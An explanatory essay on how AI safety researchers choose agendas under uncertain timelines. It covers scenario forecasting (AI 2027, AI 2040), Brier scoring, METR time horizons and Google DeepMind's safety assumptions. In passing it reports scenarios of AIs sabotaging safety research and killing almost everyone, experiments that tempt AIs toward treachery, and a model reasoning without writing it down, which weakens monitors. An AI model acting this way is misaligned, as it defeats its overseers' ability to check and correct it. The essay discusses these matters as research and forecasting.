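# Adaptive updating and committed forecasting as strategies for AI safety research

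## What a safety researcher has to decide, and the terms used

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. A doctorate in the field takes several years and a new body of theory can take longer, while AI companies release new models every few months. Anyone who starts a project therefore has to guess what sort of AI will exist when it ends. People in the field disagree about how to make that guess and how much to rely on it.

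Some safety researchers practise committed forecasting, which means they state an explicit account of how AI will develop, with dates, and base their plans on it, though they may revise it later. Others prefer adaptive updating, which means changing their beliefs and plans in proportion to new evidence. The two strategies overlap a good deal, although they sound like opposites.

### Choosing an agenda

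A research agenda is a connected set of problems that a person or team plans to pursue for some time. Choosing one means betting on how long the work will take to become useful and what kind of AI it will apply to by then.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, includes both quick and slow agendas. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, long aimed to explain the network fully by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the team now favours work likely to help either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason, Lindsey reported, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Reading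 that reasoning is one way to catch a misbehaving model, so the need for monitors that inspect the network's internal activity directly has become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly between today's AI and a good outcome.

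John Wentworth's agenda has a different timeline, with most of the benefit coming late because the practical step depends on basic theory. Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people want them to), posts a plan around the end of each year, and *The Plan* (2025) differs little from the 2023 version. The first step is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to build interpretability that "works and generalizes robustly". The practical step is then to search an AI's internal concepts for a good target and point the AI's own problem-solving at it.

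If AI able to take over most AI research arrives in 2028, a theory that matures in 2032 would come too late to shape it, while a monitor that works next spring might matter a great deal. Engineers will have discarded most of today's monitors long before 2040, so if such AI arrives then, the theory may be what people most need.

### Firm beliefs and firm plans

How firmly a researcher believes something about the future can vary independently of how firmly they commit to a course of action, though the two are easy to confuse. Four imaginary researchers illustrate this.

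| | Fixed plan | Open plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm belief** | Sure that AI will automate AI research by 2028, she leaves her doctorate for a two-year post building monitors. | Just as sure of 2028, he has no idea which safety method will matter by then, so he takes projects of three months each. |
| **Open belief** | She finds 2028 and 2045 both quite possible, and joins a five-year theory programme because the work yields little in less. | He finds both dates quite possible too, and takes a one-year grant with a date in month nine for deciding whether to go on. |

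The researcher who joins the theory programme can revise her view of the dates every week and stay where she is without being inconsistent, so long as no revision makes another job clearly better. Some work is worthless until it is finished, and a person who drops it whenever the news changes will never finish any of it. Conversely, the man with the three-month projects could be certain of a date and still not know what to do before it.

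The decision depends on more than the forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two people can accept the same forecast and choose differently because they value different outcomes, have different options, work under different constraints or tolerate different risks.

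The people best known for dated forecasts remain quite open to changing their beliefs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario, meaning a concrete story of one possible future, which may or may not carry a probability. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction, but the group has kept revising its numbers. It published forecast updates on its blog on 31 December 2025 and on 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes quarterly revision as the group's tentative policy.

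The revisions have gone both ways. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, put even odds on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His date had moved to 2028 by publication and to the end of 2030 by January 2026, then moved about a year and a half earlier in April. In November, less than three months after their previous forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a somewhat different milestone, at some point in 2027.

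People in this debate mainly disagree about whether this quarter's best guess about dates is reliable enough to base a three-year project on and, if it isn't, what to base the project on instead. Hardly anyone defends sticking to a date against the evidence.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance, as a number between 0 and 1, that an event will happen by a set time. A single forecast is hard to prove wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and there are two common ways to do it.

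Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% come true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability for event i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better.

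Suppose three people forecast ten yes-or-no questions about AI in the coming year, and five turn out yes. Ann says 50% to every question. Half of the events happen, so she is perfectly calibrated. Every answer misses by 0.5, so her Brier score, which is the average squared miss, is 0.5² = 0.25. Lower scores are better. Ben says 80% to five of the questions and 20% to the rest. Four of the first group happen and one of the second, so he is perfectly calibrated too. Eight of his answers miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, for a score of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ben knows something that Ann does not, which improves his Brier score but doesn't show in calibration alone. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but rounds his 80% to 100% and his 20% to 0%. Eight of her answers are exactly right and two miss by 1, for a score of 0.20. She has the same information as Ben, but overconfidence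 makes her score 25% worse than his.

Forecasting tournaments use scores like this to identify superforecasters, people whose measured accuracy is among the highest. Forecasts of AGI are harder to score this way because AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

### Timelines, medians and conditions

A timeline, in AI safety, is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. People often reduce it to a single year, and it matters which year they pick. In an invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 assigns 15% to arrival in 2027, 20% to 2028, 14% to 2029, 11% to 2030, and the remaining 40% spread thinly over later years, including never. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, though the forecaster gives only a 35% chance that the capability will have arrived by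 the end of that year. The median, the date with half the probability on each side, falls early in 2030, because the probabilities through the end of 2029 add up to 49%.

In AI timelines, the mode usually comes before the median, because AI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates. For Kokotajlo and colleagues, the mode at publication was 2027 and their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with a newer median, and the AI Futures Project complained about this. For Kokotajlo, such a comparison adds about a year to the actual shift in his forecast, which was two to three years.

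The stated capability matters at least as much, because two people who give very different dates may not disagree if they are forecasting different capabilities. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else is true. For example, the November forecast of Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Converting such a forecast into an unconditional one requires the probability of a slowdown and the probability of the event if a slowdown happens. If the chance of some milestone in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%. People can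 also use conditional forecasts to see what their choices would change. Sarma and colleagues want more of them for this reason, because an official can't tell from an unconditional forecast of 20% whether a particular policy would change that probability.

Lead time is the delay between starting a project and the project becoming useful. Under the invented timeline above, a project that starts in January 2027 has a 49% chance of finishing after the milestone if its lead time is three years, and a 15% chance if its lead time is one year. The longer project could still be the better choice, because it might be worth five times as much if it finishes in time, and some work keeps its value after the milestone. The calculation also leaves out whether the AI of 2030 will be the kind the project was designed for.

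### Time horizon

Many arguments about dates rely on one measurement, the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines it as the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The 50% time horizon is the amount of "serial human labor" that AIs can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026).

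METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to try the task as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI model makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way, and is shorter because models do better on short tasks.

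A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR found that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

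METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human professionals who are new to it. A "two-hour" task is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

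### Three positions

Some people favour explicit scenario forecasts. They think a researcher should write down a concrete, dated course of events and choose work that would be useful if it happened. Others would base the work on robust dynamics, which are regularities or causal tendencies that they expect to hold across many futures even where the speed of change is uncertain. A third group starts from deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on a model of the system or on the probabilities. This group wants plans that do acceptably in many futures and change at triggers, which are observable events named in advance.

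The three camps disagree on five points. The first is how good the record of past AI forecasts is, which matters because a plan that depends on predicted dates needs that record to be fairly good. The second is how far and how fast a surprising result should change a person's beliefs. The third is when to trust an expert's intuition in a field that may have changed since the expert formed it. The fourth is how to tell a robust dynamic from a trend that is about to break. The fifth is how much harm comes from committing early to the wrong thing and from waiting until it is too late to start.

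## The case for explicit scenario forecasts

People who plan from scenarios write concrete stories with dates because they think researchers can learn things from such stories that they couldn't learn from a bare probability. They don't expect every detail to come true. Most of the published case for this approach comes from the AI Futures Project, especially Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

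### What a dated story is for

Kokotajlo's main reason for writing scenarios is that doing so tests the writer's beliefs. It can show that each step of a seemingly crazy possibility makes sense, or that a seemingly reasonable one is incoherent. In the second case, he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, "You can't fix the plot holes."

In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland described how the AI 2027 team tried to write an ending in which things go well even if making advanced AI safe takes far longer than a pause of two or three months. They gave up after a while because the story needed geopolitical assumptions that they couldn't make realistic. The attempt exposed a gap in their own hopes, which they would not have found by saying only that the world would slow down if it had to.

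Writing a scenario also raises questions that the writer hadn't thought of. When Kokotajlo reached the later years of an earlier scenario, he had to decide what chatbots would say about themselves and their place in the world. He told Collier that he only thought of the question because the story had reached that point.

A scenario with dates also makes disagreements easier to locate. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, often imagine different events, and exchanging scenarios lets them see where they differ. Anyone can later compare the scenarios with what happened. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025.

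The most important argument for someone choosing a research project is about lead time. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland uses the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student might put a 10% chance on AGI arriving before graduation and decide to go because that risk is acceptable. A student who refuses to think about AGI is still acting as if it were far away, while avoiding all costly commitments means acting as if it might be near. Lifland concludes that people can't avoid acting on some assumption about when AGI will arrive, so they should at least examine that assumption.

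A doctorate in AI safety is a similar bet, and here a scenario is useful because it gives an order of events, which a timeline lacks. In AI 2027, the vote on whether to slow down comes in the same year as the automation of coding. Anyone who believed this sequence would want tools for detecting AI sabotage to be ready before coding was automated, since there would be little time to build them afterwards.

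### The 2021 essay

The method is older than the AI Futures Project. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting with an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do, because real events don't unfold that way. He also expected the world to diverge from his story quickly.

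"What 2026 Looks Like" diverged from events less than its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected. More than a year before ChatGPT's release, he predicted training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, a struggle between the United States and China over chips, and a shift in 2025 from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer. He predicted that AI assistants would become useful in 2026. He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, then argue about the confusing results. Collier notes that this happened a great deal in 2025.

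The story also got several things wrong. It put American chip controls in 2024, but they came in 2022. He thought AI agents would come from training on games such as Diplomacy, whereas companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, when it was getting worse. His largest miss was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into ideological territories, one of them with its own Christian email service and payment processor.

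A student who used this essay to plan a five-year programme starting in 2021 would have prepared for language models that act as agents and reason in text, which was about right. But if the essay had led them to work on AI propaganda, they would have focused on a problem that, as far as anyone can tell, stayed much smaller than in the essay's scenario.

It is hard to say how much this proves about the method. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to most of the events, so nobody can give the essay a Brier score, and he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the essay for doing well, and interviewers seldom seek out people whose predictions from 2021 were bad. In the essay itself, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who counted its errors against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more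 accurate, but few people had written one.

### How the authors built AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues spent more than a year on AI 2027. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the whole draft and started over.

In the finished story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and China steals its AI. OpenBrain's AIs then speed up AI research, and within about a year they reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 AIs with aims of their own kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months and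 switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

AI 2027 draws on several kinds of evidence. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 they had to estimate how far AI would speed up its own development, which they warned was much harder to predict. They noted that the progress their scenario fits into 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and AI technical work.

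Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on mathematical models built beforehand. The forecast of computing power came early and went straight into the story. For the goals that the AIs would develop, the team listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, to which Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20%. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve after that came later, when changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained reasoning that the authors had already done.

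The authors wrote the race ending first, then a hopeful one from roughly the same starting point, although they considered it less likely. Lifland says they added the second ending because they wanted to see what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were.

### Why 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped past 2027 during the drafting of *AI 2027*, and Lifland's was 2031 by publication, according to the AI Futures Project. The authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and because moving the story would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, admitted both reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

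A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but it is a poor deadline for a research project. A student who assumed that all useful work had to be finished by 2027 would have turned down projects that, by the authors' own median forecasts, had a better than even chance of finishing in time.

A realistic scenario cannot consist only of the most likely outcome at each step. Suppose that a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland told AXRP that his team tried for this reason to avoid a story that was too normal, and that they probably should have included more strange events than they did.

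### From prediction to recommendation

AI 2027 came with a statement that it was not a recommendation, but in its successor, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. According to an interview with Kokotajlo in 80,000 Hours' *#253*, the core of the plan is a deal between the two countries to slow down, with each able to verify that the other is complying. The plan also includes far more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of the technology.

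This is the long slowdown that the team could not make believable when they wrote AI 2027. A plan is judged differently from a forecast, since it can be worth following even if governments will probably reject it. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their plan plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to the summary of an episode about the plan on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*.

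Writing the plan as a story, like writing a forecast as one, lets readers see which steps are missing. One commenter on the announcement asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given the strong political motives it would have for doing so. The story also helps researchers choose what to work on. A deal that both sides can verify requires verification methods, and someone has to start developing them years before the negotiators need them.

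### Detail adds conviction and removes probability

Adding an event to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds each step likely may think the whole scenario is likely too, even though there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one step won't happen.

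The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

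Professional forecasters made the same error. At a 1982 conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave a higher average estimate, about 0.5% compared with about 0.14%, because the invasion gave them a reason to expect the break.

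In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, described asking experts to work through various possible futures for Canada and Japan. Afterwards they gave many of those futures higher probabilities than before, so much so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts with the most flexible style of thinking, who did better at ordinary forecasting. This is a problem for anyone who recommends scenarios as a way to open people's minds.

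Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and said he offers scenarios to complement ordinary probability forecasts. Lifland separates the broad claims of AI 2027, such as the timing and the AIs' misalignment, from the details. For the broad claims, the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely. They knew many of the details were improbable, but any actual future will also consist of improbable details.

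This is a good answer for a researcher who knows which parts of the story a project depends on. In the five-step example, a monitor that becomes useful after the first step has an 80% chance of being needed, whatever happens in the other four, while a tool that matters only after the fifth has a 33% chance. It would be a mistake to judge both projects by the probability of the whole story.

The answer is a weaker defence of how scenarios affect their readers. Lifland counts it as an advantage that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that some of that feeling is error. Readers can protect themselves by writing down probabilities before they start reading and checking afterwards that their probabilities for competing outcomes still add up to 100%. The second ending of AI 2027 helps only a little, because both endings follow from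 the same year of explosive progress and neither gives readers practice in imagining that progress stalls.

### The model behind the date

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, examined the code published to support AI 2027's dates. The model estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A simple version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, to the length each forecaster considered sufficient. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

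Much of the dispute concerns the shape of the curve. The authors gave a probability of roughly 40% to one on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time stays below 45 months no matter how many doublings occur, so the curve reaches infinity at that point. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 16 doublings. That takes 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and 37 months on the shrinking schedule. On that schedule, starting from 15 nanoseconds would add only about eight months. titotal argued that a model whose answer depends so little on how capable AI is today needed strong evidence for its shape, and found very little.

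The critique also draws six curves that arguably fit METR's data, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring the data points that don't fit. Their forecasts for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. The critique also points out that a graph the forecasters had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model. The physicist was most worried that people were basing life decisions on this work, and advised them to look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty".

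The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors, one of which had made the median about nine months too early. Correcting that error, along with others found by another critic and by the authors, moved the simple model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecast kept its faster-than-exponential curve. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

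The authors replied that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes. They liked the six curves and agreed about robust plans, but objected that "extreme uncertainty" gives no guidance until someone attaches numbers to it. A person who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years should act very differently from one who gives some weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies.

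When corrections to a model move its median by 27 months, a researcher can't use that median to choose between two projects that differ in length by a year. But a 30% chance of a superhuman coder within about two and a half years is large enough to change what a person works on, and declining to estimate it would not have produced a better number. The forecasters had mostly settled the scenario before they finished the model, so the corrections didn't overturn it. This also means the model never supported the scenario as much as its equations and graphs suggested.

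The group has since rebuilt the model. The rebuilt version relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when coding would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as the classic case of a prediction influencing its own outcome. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and semiconductor companies used that rate as a schedule for their research because they expected to lose if they fell behind. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

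Predictions of imminent superintelligence could be self-fulfilling, by attracting money and talent or by persuading a government that its rival is about to win. AI 2027 would have a bad effect if its readers mainly remembered that China steals the AI and America has to hurry. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If officials read the race ending and slow AI down in response, the forecast will look wrong because they heeded it.

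AI 2027 reached people in power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Neither fact shows that it changed what any company or government did. Before it came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all predicting AGI within five years, so companies already had plenty of encouragement to race.

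Forecasters can deal with part of the problem by stating their conditions. A forecast of "superhuman coders by 2029 unless governments intervene" isn't wrong if governments intervene, though it also goes untested. Forecasters can also use their influence openly, as the AI Futures Project does with AI 2040, which would count as a success if it helped bring about the events it describes.

Attaching conditions to a forecast doesn't help with mistakes that forecasters share. Sarma and colleagues point out that a common timeline can help people coordinate safety research, but that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and may err together. If most safety researchers plan from one scenario and it is wrong, they will all have neglected the same work. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for rival scenarios, partly to encourage people to write more of them. The group commends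 titotal for writing one, "Slopworld", though titotal says explicitly that it is not a forecast.

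## The case for relying on lasting dynamics instead of dates

Anyone who plans from a scenario has to give it a year, and the year is often the part they get wrong. Some people therefore want to base safety research on robust dynamics, which are claims about which way things will change and why that should hold whether the change takes three years or fifteen.

Older technologies show why dates look like a weak foundation for research plans. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern Branwen revisits a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers expected broadband and pocket-sized computers. They were right about most of it, but few of them got rich, because they started a few years too early or too late. Investors in Pets.com were also right that Americans would buy pet food online, but their shares still fell to almost nothing. The essay shows that people can get the direction right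 and still miss the date by years, though it can't show how often they get the direction right, because Branwen picked a book that had aged well.

Forecasts of AI have been just as unsteady. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that in 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 a year after that. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. They trust that shared direction more than any of the dates, because rewording a question about the same milestone can move a survey's answer by 10 to 15 years.

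### General methods and more computation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the best-known dynamic of this kind in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computation outperform others in the long run, "and by a large margin".

His explanation is that most researchers plan as though they will always have today's computers. On that assumption, the best way to improve a program is to add human knowledge, such as rules about good chess positions or facts about the vocal tract. This helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. A program that relies on search or on learning from data then overtakes the one built on human knowledge, which is harder to scale up because of what was added.

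In 1997, a computer using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton describes similar reversals in speech recognition and computer vision. Someone who concluded from the chess match that computers would win at Go within five years would have been badly wrong, but the advice to work on search and learning would still have been good.

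The lesson also applies to safety. A team that wants to stop a model from helping people build weapons could write a list of forbidden phrases or train a second model to recognise dangerous requests. The list would work right away, but the lesson implies that the second model is the better choice because it can improve as computers do.

The lesson is less useful where nobody can score the result. Search and learning did so well at chess because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that AI improved quickly at mathematics and coding because a computer could check each attempt, whereas an AI learning to run a café at a profit would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. An AI's honesty is also harder to check than its mathematics or code, so more computation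 could make AI more capable for years without making it any easier to oversee.

### What carries over to larger models

Researchers who study today's models have to hope their findings will apply to later ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, has argued both for and against this hope. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives examples of how increasing scale can produce changes in kind. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could translate after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it to translate. Its score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

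In another case, networks learning small mathematical tasks could answer every training example correctly after 1,000 steps but failed nearly all new ones. After about 100,000 steps, they suddenly began to get the new ones right too. Steinhardt counts four such shifts, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He admits that his list probably suffers from selection and recency effects.

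In a companion post, he argued that many findings survive these shifts. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Networks changed a great deal over the next nine years, but as far as he knew they all still had this weakness, and the main partial remedy was still to train on such altered images. He compared this to biology, where a group of researchers chose to study viruses that infect bacteria and made discoveries that also held for animals and people. One reader replied that those biologists already knew a lot about people. The reader thought someone studying today's models to learn about superintelligence was more like an alien who had studied only *E. coli* and might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

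Steinhardt thinks that a finding carries over when some mechanism makes it do so, but that people often recognise the mechanism only afterwards. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies, as a rule, on directions with a known cause, because they would have had good reason not to study the bacteria.

Some of the sudden changes may also come from how researchers measure performance. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that many apparent leaps disappeared when they used measures that were fairer to small models. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its score jumps from about 11% (0.8¹⁰) to about 60% (0.95¹⁰), even though the underlying skill improved smoothly. But for a person who needs all ten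 digits, the tool still goes from useless to fairly useful, so a smooth curve on a better measure is only partly reassuring.

### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply this way of thinking to a whole research programme. They name five assumptions about how AI will develop, explain what research each one justifies, and in places say what would prove them wrong.

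The researchers assume that companies will keep building advanced AI as they do now, by using more and more computation and data for learning and search, with better algorithms to get more from both. Learning needs a signal that indicates which actions are good, so the researchers put much of their effort into producing accurate signals. Because these signals take a lot of resources to produce, they also work on lightweight monitors that pass only the most suspicious outputs to a full check. The assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalls, much of the research will lose its relevance, but much of the danger will also go away. If a new kind of AI takes over, many of the plans will no longer fit, and the researchers will have to start again.

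Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will keep improving after it matches the best humans. Their examples are Go, protein structure prediction and chess, where the strongest program had a rating of 3643 by 2024, against a human record of 2882. Since then, an AI has also disproved a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If AI does keep improving, human checkers will eventually fall behind, so they want AI systems to help with the checking. They expect AI to do most of the intellectual work of safety research in the end.

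Their only assumptions about timing are that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive and that it could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach made of measures that a company could quickly add to its existing model training. They leave slower, more foundational research out of the paper, even though they think it might bring greater benefits.

Another assumption is that AI might speed up its own development. The studies Shah and colleagues cite estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the research effort, which leads to r further doublings. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The estimate for computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for several other fields have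 a median above 1, but the data are too limited to rule out a lower figure. Shah and colleagues conclude that they should be ready for acceleration, which means using AI to speed up safety research as well.

Finally, they assume that general ability will not jump far ahead of the computation, data and research effort that go into it. They can tolerate sudden improvements only if these are not too large, not too frequent and limited to narrow skills. Such gradual progress would let them test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without needing a method that works on an AI of any strength.

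The continuity assumption is the clearest example of a dynamic without a date, because it measures progress against inputs rather than calendar time. If AIs did five years of research in one year, progress would look sudden to an onlooker but steady relative to the work done. The people who have to read the test results would still have only a year. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also be helping with safety work, but they say it is hard to predict whether it will help safety research as much as capabilities research. Without that help, the continuity assumption would be of little use even if it were true.

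Shah and colleagues also rely on dates. They defend the continuation of current methods mainly for the five years to 2030, because they think they can make informed estimates only that far ahead.

### Resilience under many forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for lasting features in society more than in the technology. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar accidents, like the one an insurer uses to price a policy, and no set of rules like those a poker player calculates from. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

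They think resilience, by which they mean acting before a shock so that it does less damage, meets this standard. They argue that early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge as an exception that encouraging competition and the release of open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

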